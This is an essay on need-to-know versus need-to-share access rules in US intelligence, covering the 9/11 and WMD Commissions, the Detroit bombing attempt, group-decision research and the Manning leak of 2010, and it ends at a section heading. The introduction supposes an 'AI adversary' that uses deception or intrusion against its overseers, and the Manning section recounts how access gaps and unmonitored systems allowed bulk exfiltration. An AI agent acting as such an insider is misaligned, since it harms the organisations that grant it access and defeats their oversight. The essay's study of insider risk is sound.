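# Need to Know and Need to Share: Weighing Secrecy Against Access, from 9/11 to AI Adversaries

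## Who could see a secret before and after 9/11

Need to know and need to share are competing rules for how widely an organisation shares secrets among people it already trusts. Under need to know, a vetted person may see a secret only if their work requires it. Under need to share, which American officials took up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies should open their information to one another by default. Wide access lets people connect facts held in different offices, but it also lets a disloyal or deceived employee take more. Narrow access limits that loss but can leave nobody with the whole picture. The Congressional Research Service, in *Intelligence Information* (2011), described this as a paradox central to intelligence work, in that a secret has value only if it reaches the people who can use it, but every additional reader adds to the risk of a leak.

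An insider is any person or AI system with authorised access that could misuse it. Until recently insiders were people, and the officials who rewrote American access rules in the 2000s had human insiders in mind. Companies and governments now also give access to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps. The worrying case is a capable AI adversary, an AI system able to use deception, persuasion or intrusion to pursue aims against the people responsible for it.

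### Clearances, compartments and two networks

An American official who wants to read a classified document must pass two tests, which were the same before 2001. The first is clearance, an official finding that a person is trustworthy enough for secrets up to a given level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). Investigators look into the person's background, and the employing agency approves the result. The second is need to know, which is decided by whoever holds the document rather than by a central office. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, explained in *Information Sharing* (2005) that officials must make sure this need exists before passing on classified material, even to a colleague who has every necessary clearance. It also found that these decisions followed agency policies, or unstated habits,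 that varied widely.

Some secrets are also held in compartments, which are open only to people admitted by name, whatever their clearance. To join a compartment, a person needs explicit permission, signs a nondisclosure agreement and receives a briefing on the programme, and the agency records their name in a register. A Top Secret clearance makes someone eligible for a compartment but does not by itself admit them to any.

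The material travels on separate networks. SIPRNet is the Defense Department's network for information up to the Secret level, and JWICS is the network for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Defense Department officials told the Senate in March 2011 that SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in their department alone, according to the Congressional Research Service. Adam Rice, a security specialist who had used SIPRNet in the Army Special Forces, told The Washington Times (2010) that it was basically a parallel internet where a logged-on user could get at more or less anything. He knew only what he had seen during his own service, but Pentagon testimony the following year supports his account.

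Networks change who makes the need-to-know decision. An official who hands over a paper file can ask why the other person wants it, but an official who posts a report to a classified website never meets the people who later read it.

### The 9/11 Commission's diagnosis

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Investigators later found that many clues to the plot had been scattered across the files of different government agencies. Some analysts had tried to share what they knew, but officials enforcing a "wall" between intelligence work and law enforcement had stopped them.

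*How to Do It?* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, takes about three pages to make the argument that changed American access rules. It describes three kinds of failure. In some cases, an agency had useful information but nobody asked for it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had undistributed material that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the future hijackers, in January 2000. In other cases, an agency distributed information, but only in a compartmented channel. Sometimes a person asked for information that the holder could not share.

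The commissioners argued that all of these involved a system that required people to demonstrate a need to know before anyone shared information with them. Such a system works only if the holder of a fact can tell in advance who will need it. That was often a fair assumption during the Cold War, when agencies counted tanks and missiles, each had its speciality, and they exchanged finished reports about targets that everybody already recognised. It is much harder to tell who will need a fact about a terrorist plot. The significance of a visa application may depend on a phone call that another agency intercepted, so an official deciding whether a colleague needs the visa file would have to know what the colleague already knows.

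The commissioners also thought that need to know assumed inadvertent disclosure does more harm than wider sharing does good. They rejected that assumption as outdated and blamed incentives for its survival. Officials faced criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much but none for sharing too little, and nobody was held responsible for the long-term harm of classifying too much.

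The diagnosis is persuasive as a general point but fits some cases better than others. Nobody invoked need to know to keep the al Hazmi material from an analyst, because no analyst asked for it. Analysts lacked discovery, the ability to learn that a report exists, which is distinct from the ability to read it. Earlier in the same chapter, the commissioners warned that "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" were labels for symptoms. Their deeper complaint was that no one had been in charge of managing each case across the agencies. Their leading proposals were a National Counterterrorism Center and a national intelligence director, and they recommended wider access among other changes.

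### The remedy, part by part

"Need to share" became a slogan, and as a slogan it suggests that the Commission wanted agencies simply to open their files. The design was more careful. Suppose the NSA intercepts a call in which a man in Hamburg mentions a flight. Under the Commission's proposal:

1. The author of the report separates the content (a man, a city, a flight) from the source and method (which phone, tapped how) at the moment of writing.
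2. The report begins with the most shareable version that still means something, so that the largest possible number of people can read some form of it.
3. A reader who needs more can query further, and the rules of the network determine whether the reader gets it.
4. Each query leaves an audit trail, a record of who opened, copied or searched for what.
5. Agencies keep their own databases, but staff elsewhere can search them, and the controls apply to each piece of data and not just to entry to the network.

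The commissioners took much of this from the Markle Foundation's task force on national security. The government had widely discussed the task force's "trusted information network" but had not implemented it by 2004.

The third part still requires a person or a piece of software to decide whether the reader's further question deserves an answer. The need-to-know judgement therefore remains, but it is made later, when the reader has seen the outline of the report and can say why the rest matters. That is a better time to judge than the day of writing, when the author has to guess. It only helps if the outline contains enough to prompt the question. The commissioners remarked that the questions may never come unless experts at the "edge" of the network can readily find the clues.

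The fourth and fifth parts, control over data and an audit trail, provide nearly all the protection against a disloyal insider. Control over data can stop a theft by refusing a report to a clerk who has no plausible interest in it. An audit trail doesn't block a theft, but it identifies the thief afterwards and deters anyone who expects somebody to read the log. A government that adopted the sharing half of the design and postponed these two parts would have taken on the risk of insider theft with little protection against it.

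### Why a rigid rule fails on a network

In March 2005 the WMD Commission reached a conclusion similar to the 9/11 Commission's, but it argued from the way networks operate rather than from past failures. Its example was Intelink, which gives intelligence staff something like a private version of the web, with search, email and chat. A rigid need-to-know rule requires a judgement about each reader and each report, but people who post reports on Intelink cannot know when a given user "needs" a given piece of information. The commissioners concluded that users must have access to everything broadly available on the network, subject to their clearance and privacy rules.

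That arrangement is more open than the one the 9/11 Commission had described, in which a wide audience would see an outline and have to ask for the rest. Under it, anyone with clearance can read the full report unless somebody has specially restricted it. The difference may be slight among a few thousand analysts, but it becomes very large on a network with several hundred thousand users.

The commissioners did not wave the danger away. They wrote that adding scores of professionals to a shared system without adequate controls could compromise sources and methods, and that even an inadvertent compromise can lead to dead agents. So they attached safeguards:

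- strong proof of each user's identity, for example by biometrics
- software that picks out users whose behaviour is unusual, with inquiries into why a person had opened a particular report
- lists of named readers for information of extraordinary sensitivity
- terminals that store nothing locally and cannot write to a CD

All of this technology, they noted, was already on sale.

Named lists bring back the original problem, because analysts cannot request access to a group they do not know exists. The commissioners proposed a catalogue like the ones libraries keep for books in closed stacks. It would give each restricted collection a number, a short summary and a contact who could decide quickly on access. The commissioners conceded that some summaries would be too sensitive to share even with cleared staff.

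They also wanted one office to be responsible for both sharing and security. Until the recent push for openness, they wrote, the security side "held all the trump cards", because officials were held accountable for leaks but never for withholding information. Advocates for sharing and for security reported up separate chains of command that met only at high levels, so small disputes went unresolved and large ones went to people with no time for them.

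### The 2004 act and the Information Sharing Environment

In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. It created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies, with principal authority to ensure "maximum availability of and access to intelligence information", consistent with national security. It also gave the National Counterterrorism Center a right to all information relevant to terrorist plots.

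Section 1016 of the act, now in the U.S. Code's *Homeland Security Information Sharing*, instructed the President to create an Information Sharing Environment. The law defines this as "an approach" to sharing terrorism information among federal, state, local and tribal bodies and private firms, rather than as a computer system. Congress adopted much of the 9/11 Commission's design. The Environment was to control "access to data rather than just systems and networks" and to include audits, authentication and access controls. The President had to issue guidelines so that agencies would release information in its most shareable form, for instance by using tearlines, which separate the data in a report from its sources and methods so the data can be shared. Congress also asked agency heads to reduce over-classification and needless requirements for the originating agency's approval.

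The power to enforce any of this was weaker. A program manager was to run the Environment, but within months the WMD Commission complained that the post was essentially advisory, with no budget power over sharing programmes. In October 2005 President Bush ordered each agency that held terrorism information to give prompt access to the heads of other agencies with counterterrorism duties. In 2007 Congress gave the manager more authority, authorised up to 40 staff and extended the scheme to homeland security information and weapons of mass destruction. It also required "continuous, real-time, and immutable audit capabilities", but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

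Even so, the manager's office wrote standards for systems that other people built. Kshemendra Paul, who held the post in 2011, compared the job to highway construction in which his office did not pour the concrete. Congress moved responsibility for the Environment from the President to the Director of National Intelligence in 2019 and back in 2020, and in 2022 it repealed the requirement for performance reports. Without those reports, it is hard to judge from outside how much the Environment still does.

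### Directive 501 and the "responsibility to provide"

The largest change to daily practice inside the intelligence agencies came from Intelligence Community Directive 501, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued at the very end of the Bush administration. The directive, *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community* (2009), makes agencies stewards of the information they collect, with a predominant "responsibility to provide" it. Staff must, in turn, look for information that might help their work and request it once they find it.

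An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who is studying a smuggling ring might suspect that the CIA has reports on one of the ring's members. Before the directive, the analyst would have had to guess that the reports existed, find out who held them and persuade that person to share them. Under the directive, the analyst searches a catalogue. If the CIA has not released a report's full text, the entry must at least describe the report well enough for the analyst to judge its relevance, and must explain how to request it. The analyst then tells the CIA's steward their role and why the work requires the report. The steward is a senior official responsible for that type of reporting.

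The steward must accept that explanation as satisfying need to know unless specific information contradicts it. The steward can refuse only if the law bars sharing the report or if "specific, articulable facts" show that the risk of providing it significantly outweighs the analyst's need for it. The steward must also weigh the risk of refusing, such as an incomplete or mistaken judgement that then informs policy. The analyst gets the reasons for a refusal in writing and can appeal to a review board. Unresolved disputes go to the Director of National Intelligence.

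This scheme keeps need to know but reverses the burden of proof. The Congressional Research Service made a related point when it suggested that the choice between need to know and need to share may be a false one, since everybody agrees that information must reach the people who genuinely need it, however many there are. The dispute is over who has to prove what, and to whom.

The directive had exceptions that kept the most sensitive compartments closed. If an agency head thought even confirming a report's existence would endanger a source, they could withhold it from discovery until the Director ruled on the exemption. Only staff their agency head had identified could search for reports.

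The Environment applied across the whole government but concerned terrorism and related threats, while Directive 501 concerned every kind of intelligence but bound only the intelligence agencies. Ordinary diplomatic reporting on a Defense Department network fell mostly outside both reforms. The largest leak of the period occurred there in 2010, when an Army private copied a database of State Department cables.

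### Which safeguards the government built

Officials made most progress on discovery. Directive 501 gave agencies until June 2009 to make their finished analytic reports searchable, which led to a Library of National Intelligence. According to *Improving Protection While Expanding Access*, an account of how the agencies carried out the directive, the Library covered more than three million products. It used tagged data, auditing and attribute-based access, in which software compares facts about the reader (such as clearance and assignment) with the tags on the report. For finished analysis, this was close to what the 9/11 Commission had asked for. Raw intelligence and databases were to follow in phases. Directive 501 was still on the official list of directives in 2026, and ODNI's *ICD 504*, a later directive, requires agencies to list their data in a common catalogue, again with exemptions.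 In 2025 a presidential order again pressed agencies to open their data to one another.

The tearline provision in the 2004 act and older guidelines that Directive 501 left in force also made separating content from sources a formal requirement. These rules are weaker evidence than a count of reports that used tearlines.

Auditing lagged behind access. Directive 501 allowed the number of people who could retrieve reports to be limited to what agencies could adequately audit, so its drafters evidently doubted that the tools were ready. In March 2011 intelligence officials were still describing a shared audit framework as a plan for the next fiscal year, and a bill then before Congress set October 2013 as the deadline for automated detection of insider threats. The delay was clearer on SIPRNet. After the March 2011 hearing, more than six years after the 2004 act, two senior Defense Department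 officials, Ferguson and Takai, told senators that they had established the "first formal" programme to assess compliance with the rules of access to classified networks, the Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported.

Control over data was further behind on SIPRNet. Agencies got guidance on attribute-based access only in November 2010. In 2011, Serbu reported for Federal News Network, usernames and passwords still restricted access to parts of the network. The Pentagon planned to issue 500,000 smart cards by the end of 2012, but the secure factory that made them had limited capacity, and the computers that needed card readers were spread around the world. Ferguson and Takai told the Senate that a major cause of the 2010 leak was the amount of data available with "little or no access controls". By March 2011, the Pentagon had disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet machines,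 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). This was six years after the WMD Commission suggested terminals that cannot write to a CD, and after the cables had been taken.

Part of the explanation is that opening a network is quick and cheap, while labelling every document and identifying every reader takes years and a great deal of equipment. But the Pentagon had also chosen wide access. Ferguson told the senators, as reported in Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011), that the department "took a risk" for the sake of agility, so that forces could reach into any database. That was a reasonable aim with two wars under way. However, the 2010 leak tested wide access without most of the controls that both commissions had attached to it, so it is weaker evidence about the design they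 proposed.

It is harder to say whether the full design would have held. Markle's *The Sweet Spot*, published after the WikiLeaks disclosures, still expressed confidence that agencies could balance secrecy and access if they tied access to an authorised use, meaning a reader's mission and permissions, and kept audit records that nobody could alter. Congress had asked the President in 2007 to study an authorised-use standard. But a reader with a real assignment can describe their mission honestly and still take whatever it gives them access to. The remaining defence against that person is for someone to read the audit log in time.

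## The 2009 airliner plot: reports shared but not joined

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it approached Detroit from Amsterdam. His bomb caught fire but did not explode. It injured him and two other passengers, and the crew restrained him. Government Executive's *Senate probe finds 14 failures in Christmas bomb attempt* (2010) attributed the passengers' survival to the failure of the bomb, which he had hidden in his underwear.

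The plot tested the reforms that followed 9/11. Directive 501, with its "responsibility to provide", was eleven months old, and Congress had created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) five years earlier to bring all terrorism intelligence together. American agencies already had reports about Abdulmutallab. The White House (2010) published a summary of its review of what had gone wrong in January. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) followed in May, but the committee kept most of its evidence classified.

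### What the agencies held

On 18 November, five weeks before the flight, Abdulmutallab's father went to the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria. He told officers he feared that his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to travel to Yemen. Embassy officials recommended that Washington put the son on the No Fly List.

Most of the other clues arrived between mid-October and late December. Some concerned the plans of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the group's branch in Yemen. Others concerned a man who was working with AQAP and whom officials only later took to be Abdulmutallab. The father had given a full name but knew of no plot, while other reports described a plot and only partly identified the man. The pieces lay in several places:

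- The State Department had the father's warning and a record of Abdulmutallab's valid US visa.
- The CIA had reports related to him, including one that it did not send out until after the attack.
- The NSA had information that partly identified him.
- The FBI's systems contained relevant reports.
- NCTC had an entry for him in its general database of known and suspected terrorists, and its staff could search the other agencies' databases.

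According to the White House, "all-source" analysts (those who combine every kind of intelligence) at both the CIA and NCTC could have read all of this before the flight. The government had given the two agencies overlapping duties so that one might catch what the other missed.

An entry in NCTC's general database did not stop anyone from flying. To do that, officials had to move the name onto a watchlist, which required a minimum amount of evidence. The staff who handled the embassy's cable judged that the father's warning fell short. More evidence was available in databases they had access to, but NCTC's watchlisting office normally processed what it received without further research.

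The State Department relied on the intelligence agencies to say who was dangerous. A misspelling of Abdulmutallab's name led its staff to believe at first that he had no valid visa. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought a search by passport number, or one that tolerated spelling errors, would probably have found the visa.

The two inquiries drew different lessons from the visa. The White House reasoned that the State Department would have revoked it only if the intelligence agencies had first joined the reports and put him on a watchlist. The committee thought the department should have revoked it on its own, because embassy officers had already told the consulate that they suspected "involvement with Yemeni-based extremists". If the committee was right, one office could have kept him off the plane using only the information it already had.

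### Fourteen points of failure

The committee listed fourteen points of failure. Its list follows the path of the reports from office to office, so it mixes different kinds of mistake. Sorted by cause, the points look like this:

| What went wrong | Points on the committee's list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Officials did not send reports to people who could have used them | 3, 5 | 2 |
| An analyst could not open reports | 8 | 1 |
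| Staff did not search for, or did not connect, reports their agencies held | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 | 6 |
| Analysts concentrated on threats inside Yemen | 14 | 1 |
| Officials did not revoke the visa or put him forward for a watchlist | 1, 2, 13 | 3 |
| The NSA did not pursue chances to collect more | 11 | 1 |

Failures to share reports and failures to connect them overlap a little. Point 12 covers analysts who neither connected key reports nor made sure that others received them. Point 4 covers a regional division at CIA headquarters that did not search other databases. On that point, the committee recommended that the CIA report how many more staff could now use its main counterterrorism database, so some of the failure may have been due to a lack of access.

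Nobody seems to have held back the unsent reports on purpose, and the committee found "no intent to limit access" in the CIA's uneven distribution. It recommended a two-day limit for sending out urgent reports, and told agencies to ensure that temporary staff postings did not delay this work. The delays and gaps in distribution affected officers outside the CIA and NCTC who followed Yemen and might have recognised what the late report meant.

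In the one clear case of blocked access, an FBI counterterrorism analyst could not open relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because someone had set up her computer profile incorrectly. No official had decided that she lacked a need to know. The committee thought she might have identified the threat with a correct profile, which is plausible but impossible to check.

Most of the remaining failures happened among people with access. An office in the CIA's counterterrorism centre searched the agency's database for Abdulmutallab's name, but the search was too limited to find the key reports. The office's analysts did not link those reports to his father's account. At NCTC, nobody was assigned to follow every lead about AQAP and the United States.

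The White House concluded in its summary that information sharing "does not appear to have contributed" to the failure, because nobody had prevented the relevant analysts from reading what they needed. But the summary also lists the late release of a finished intelligence report among the human errors. After a closed hearing, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Kit Bond, who led the committee, said more bluntly that CIA material and signals intelligence "never reached the proper places".

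The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The White House asked whether the two agencies responsible for connecting the reports could read them, and they could. The senators also considered everyone else who might have noticed something. Wider distribution would have given more people a chance to do so, but it would not have fixed the failure of the people who already had the reports and the duty to connect them.

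Experts disagreed over how much more access would help. The committee asked whether every counterterrorism analyst in every intelligence agency should be able to see all counterterrorism intelligence. A separate panel under John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, endorsed three of the committee's classified recommendations but opposed one that would have expanded access to certain counterterrorism information. The committee stood by that recommendation.

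### Too many reports and too many databases

Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress that the 2009 failure was one of understanding intelligence, unlike the 2001 failure to collect or share it. Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, replied in their own views added to the report that some of the same errors had come back. Both had taken part in the congressional inquiry into 9/11.

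One of these was weak technology. Several analysts told the committee that they could not link the reports because they had to search a huge volume of material on top of their daily work. Some had to run the same search in several databases. NCTC officials admitted that they had no technical means of following every lead, so they relied on their staff's complex searches and memory. The CIA had similar trouble with its main counterterrorism database.

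This finding complicates the case for wider access. Each new source that an agency opens to its analysts gives them more to search. If the tools stay the same, an analyst with access to everything may be no more likely to find the report that matters. The committee asked for systems that could connect related reports automatically.

Russell Travers, a senior NCTC official, testified in March 2010 that privacy and policy concerns restricted searches across domestic and foreign intelligence databases more than technical limits did, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the separation was therefore deliberate and protected Americans' privacy. Merging the databases would have weakened that protection, a drawback that the debate over leaks tends to leave out.

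Chambliss and Burr also thought that nobody was in charge, as the 9/11 Commission had complained in 2004. NCTC told the committee that no one body had sole responsibility for linking pieces of intelligence. Its daily report, "Threats and Threads", tracked only the most serious threats, and no single office at NCTC examined the rest. The senators accepted that overlapping work is a useful check but wanted one agency to be accountable for the result.

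The committee admitted that it had the benefit of hindsight. Officials told it repeatedly that the reports on Abdulmutallab had been among thousands of others and that other threats had seemed more pressing. That is a fair defence of individual analysts, and it also means the reports look much easier to connect in an account of one plot than they did in December 2009.

### Fort Hood, where access was missing

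Seven weeks before the Detroit attempt, on 5 November 2009, Army Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed twelve service members and a civilian at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. Hasan had earlier exchanged messages with the subject of an unrelated FBI terrorism investigation, so the government had some warning. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins investigated, and the Congressional Research Service drew on their findings.

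The FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces include officials on loan from other agencies. Lieberman and Collins found that these officials often lacked adequate access to databases, even though the FBI relied on them to lead investigations. It was unclear whether they represented their home agencies or belonged to the FBI's team, and the FBI tended not to share its information with them. This is close to the pattern the 9/11 Commission had described, in which the people doing the work could not see what the organisation knew.

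Even here, access was only part of the problem. The FBI had both Hasan's first messages and his later ones but could not easily link them. Lieberman and Collins cited this as one reason the government did not intervene. They argued for wider sharing, saying that a fact that does not trouble one analyst may complete the puzzle for another. That is true only if the second analyst finds the fact and recognizes its importance.

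### Why people with the pieces may not join them

Psychologists have studied a simpler form of this problem in the laboratory. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), 228 students worked in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of sixteen facts, and other students had rated such facts beforehand as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. Anyone who knew all the facts had reason to prefer A.

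In some groups every member read all the facts. In others, the researchers divided the facts so that each person's share was misleading. In one version, each student learned all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one bad one. Together the four students still had every fact and could have pooled them by talking. The researchers also warned them in the instructions that other members might know different things.

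Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the groups with divided information. Discussion made the choices slightly worse. In the version that favoured B, 61% of students preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus explained this with what they called biased sampling. A group mentions only some of what its members know, and a fact known to everyone has more chances of coming up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of raising it, a fact that all four members know comes up about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to remember and argue for whatever supports the view they already hold. In memory tests, students in the divided groups recalled more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, but no more of his bad points, which their colleagues could have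 told them.

In another version, the researchers split the students' first impressions between B and C so that no consensus would form at the start. These groups did no better, although the researchers had expected disagreement to help. All seven of the divided groups that chose A happened to include at least two members who already preferred him.

Later work suggests that the effect is general. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 experiments of this type. They found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than fully informed groups, according to a later study of group discussion, *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. "Eight times less likely" is ambiguous. If 80% of fully informed groups succeed, about 10% of the others would succeed if the figure compares success rates, or about 33% if it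 compares odds, and either would be a large loss. According to the same study, larger groups tend to talk longer and spend more of that time on facts everybody already knows, without necessarily deciding better.

### How far students resemble analysts

The students came from introductory psychology courses and took part to meet a course requirement. They had one meeting and no notes, whereas analysts have training, written records and weeks to return to a question, all of which should help them. But the students received a short list of relevant facts, while Abdulmutallab's name was among thousands of reports, and nobody had told the analysts which ones belonged together.

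Stasser and Stewart suggested in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* that groups may overlook less information when they believe a problem has a provably correct answer, and they tested the idea with a murder mystery. The question of whether a man is about to attack an aircraft has a correct answer, but analysts seldom know whether their files hold enough evidence to find it, so their task is closer to making a judgement than to solving a puzzle.

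Stasser and Titus also divided the facts among group members in a way meant to mislead them. They pointed out that if each member's share is a fair sample of the whole, the group will tend to start with the right preference and have little to correct. Reporting in late 2009 was probably closer to the misleading arrangement, because the best-known intelligence pointed towards attacks in Yemen. That is a guess about one case, though, and the experiments can't show how often intelligence agencies fail.

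The experiments most closely resemble the meetings and video conferences in which counterterrorism officials discussed current threats. They are less like the case of a CIA officer who ran a narrow name search alone. Still, they help explain why the overlap between the CIA and NCTC gave so little protection. Both agencies' analysts were concentrating on Yemen, so the second check tended to miss what the first had missed. Like the analysts, the students were free to pool their facts, but that was not enough to ensure that they did.

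### The successes credited to sharing

Officials do credit wider sharing with successes. The Congressional Research Service gave an "often mentioned" example, the 2009 arrest of Najibullah Zazi before he could set off explosives in the New York subway, but did not identify which exchange of information led to him. The White House review also said that analysts had stopped many plots since 9/11 that the public would never hear about. That may be true, but outsiders cannot examine those successes as they can the failures, and the people making the claim also ran or supervised the system.

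The other prominent example is the operation that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. The Congressional Research Service cites a statement that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, made on the day the raid became public. He attributed the success to cooperation among the CIA, the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. This is good evidence that agencies gain by working together, but it is weaker evidence for opening files by default, because three agencies hunting a man they have already identified can share what they know with a short list of named people. The old need-to-know rule allowed that.

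## Manning and the State Department cables, 2010

Chelsea Manning, an Army private first class then known as Bradley Manning, was an intelligence analyst in Iraq. While officials in Washington were asking why nobody had connected the reports on Abdulmutallab, she was copying hundreds of thousands of classified documents that her account allowed her to open. She gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that published secret documents without identifying its sources. She uploaded her first large batch in January 2010, the month the White House released its review of the Detroit attempt.

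### How embassy cables reached SIPRNet

American embassies report to Washington in cables, formal messages that often contain candid judgements of foreign leaders. More than 65 agencies told the State Department which subjects they needed, and it automatically forwarded the matching cables to them. Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, described this system to the Senate in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011).

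A second route to the cables opened in 2006 with a new database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon had agreed to pay for it the year before, according to Warrick (2010), in *WikiLeaks cable dump reveals flaws of State Department's information-sharing tool*. The database made cables searchable over SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network. Cables had previously gone to agencies that had asked for their subjects, but now anyone with a Secret clearance and a SIPRNet account could look through the whole collection.

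Embassy staff added a cable to the database by tagging it with a six-letter code, SIPDIS. A department official told Warrick that many did so by rote, without fully understanding what the code did. As a result, embarrassing material about German Chancellor Angela Merkel ended up in a collection meant to help soldiers and intelligence officers spot threats. The collection also grew as the number of embassies on SIPRNet rose from 125 in 2002 to 180 by 2005, according to PBS's *digging into wikileaks cablegate*.

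The database was a finalist for an Excellence in Government award in 2006, and John Negroponte, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote that the State Department was setting an example for other agencies. In May 2010, the month the Army arrested Manning, a later director, Dennis Blair, asked the department to add diplomats' emails as well, but Secretary of State Hillary Clinton refused.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether a particular reader needed a particular cable. Kennedy told a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing on 10 March 2011 that it would be a grave mistake for his department to decide which private or lieutenant in 65 agencies should see what, and that the receiving agency had to control its own people (*Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012). But Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told the same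 hearing that the owner of each site on SIPRNet decided who could enter it. Officials also gave different accounts of who owned Net-Centric Diplomacy, which Kennedy called a Defense Department database and Warrick called the State Department's.

Inside the State Department, by contrast, access to cables depended on a person's work. Staff on the French desk received one set and staff on the Japan desk another. The department applied need to know to its own diplomats but gave several hundred thousand outsiders unrestricted access to the database.

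### What Manning took, and how

According to the Army appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Manning*, published on FindLaw, Manning deployed to a base in Iraq in October 2009 as an "all-source" analyst. Her job included downloading reports of attacks and other incidents, indexing them and plotting them on maps. By all accounts she was very good at the work.

She also searched government databases for items that WikiLeaks had said it wanted. The theft itself needed little skill:

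1. She copied incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan onto a CD in the secure room where she worked.
2. She carried the disc to her quarters and moved the files to her own laptop, then to a memory card.
3. On leave in Maryland, she uploaded them to WikiLeaks.

Back in Iraq, Manning used the same method for a cable about a diplomatic dispute involving Iceland, a video from a helicopter attack, and assessments of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. In late March 2010 she installed Wget, a free program that can download files in bulk unattended. The program bypassed the State Department's search page and contacted the server directly. Investigators found evidence that she had downloaded about 250,000 cables this way.

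Writable discs were so common in the room that a disc used to steal files did not stand out. In an online chat in May 2010, Manning described bringing in a disc labelled "Lady Gaga", erasing the music and writing the files over it while colleagues watched videos at their workstations. Ferguson told the senators that the Pentagon had already blocked thumb drives, but not CDs.

The totals in the table come from the court, from Pentagon testimony and, for the Iraq and Afghan reports, from The Washington Times (2017).

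| Material | Amount | WikiLeaks began publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a helicopter attack in Iraq | 1 | 5 April 2010 |
| Incident reports, Afghanistan | over 90,000 | late July 2010 |
| Incident reports, Iraq | over 400,000 | late October 2010 |
| State Department cables | about 250,000 | late November 2010 |
| Guantánamo detainee assessments | 700 | 25 April 2011 |

Manning was caught because she described the theft in the same chat to Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had contacted online, and he reported her on 25 May 2010. No alarm had detected it. Senator Susan Collins pointed out at the hearing that her own credit card company noticed odd charges almost at once, yet the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months.

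Ferguson explained that the Pentagon had worried mostly about outside intruders. In 2008 it had begun installing the Host Based Security System, software that monitors each computer and reports to a central office. At the time of the thefts, about 40% of systems in the continental United States had it. Systems in the war zone did not, because units there ran a mix of systems that would each have needed separate work.

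### The prosecution

Manning pleaded guilty to some charges. In 2013 a military judge convicted her of others, including six counts under the Espionage Act, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge. Her sentence was 35 years. On 17 January 2017 President Obama commuted it to the time she had served plus 120 days, but her convictions stood. According to the Knight Institute's *United States v. Manning* (2018), the appeals court rejected her argument that the First Amendment protected the disclosures on 31 May 2018.

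One count charged Manning with exceeding her authorised access to a computer. She replied that she had been entitled to open the cables she took. The court upheld the conviction because Wget was unauthorised software that bypassed the normal route to the files. The judges wrote that it would "present a different issue" if she had clicked through the portal for each of the seventy-five classified cables in question. The access rules were so loose that her guilt on this count depended on her download tool, and her lack of any work reason to read about Iceland was not enough to decide it.

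### How much harm the releases did

The Defense Intelligence Agency led a task force to assess the damage. Staff from more than 20 agencies went line by line through over 740,000 pages that WikiLeaks had or might have obtained. BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports* drew on more than 300 heavily censored pages of the resulting reviews, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

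The reviewers had "high confidence" that the Iraq documents would have no direct personal impact on past or present American leaders there, and they expected the Afghan documents to have no significant strategic effect on operations. They were much more worried about local people who had helped American forces. According to a June 2011 summary, the releases had put the lives of cooperating Afghans, Iraqis and others at increased risk. A separate team studied 111,000 leaked records about roadside bombs and predicted more intimidation or assassination of the people identified in them, as well as changes in insurgents' tactics.

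Manning's lawyers had seen assessments that the public had not. According to *Damage Assessments*, a compilation of material from the trial, they wrote that the task force had found all the information to be dated, low-level opinion or already widely known. They also cited Robert Gates, Defense Secretary at the time of the releases, who had called some of the public alarm "fairly significantly overwrought".

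These accounts are partly compatible, because an old report of a village meeting may be useless to a foreign general and still endanger the man it names. But the lawyers' use of "all" is hard to reconcile with the June 2011 summary, and as defence counsel they had an obvious interest in the strongest reading. The released passages, however, are forecasts of risk, not counts of people actually harmed.

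Diplomatic harm is even harder to measure. Kennedy told Warrick that trust built up over many years had "ruptured" all over the world, and he told the Senate that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the hearing, had noticed foreign leaders half-joking that they hoped their remarks would not turn up on WikiLeaks. Both men were in a position to know, and their reports are plausible, but neither offered a way to tell how much information foreign governments had stopped sharing.

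### Closing the exits

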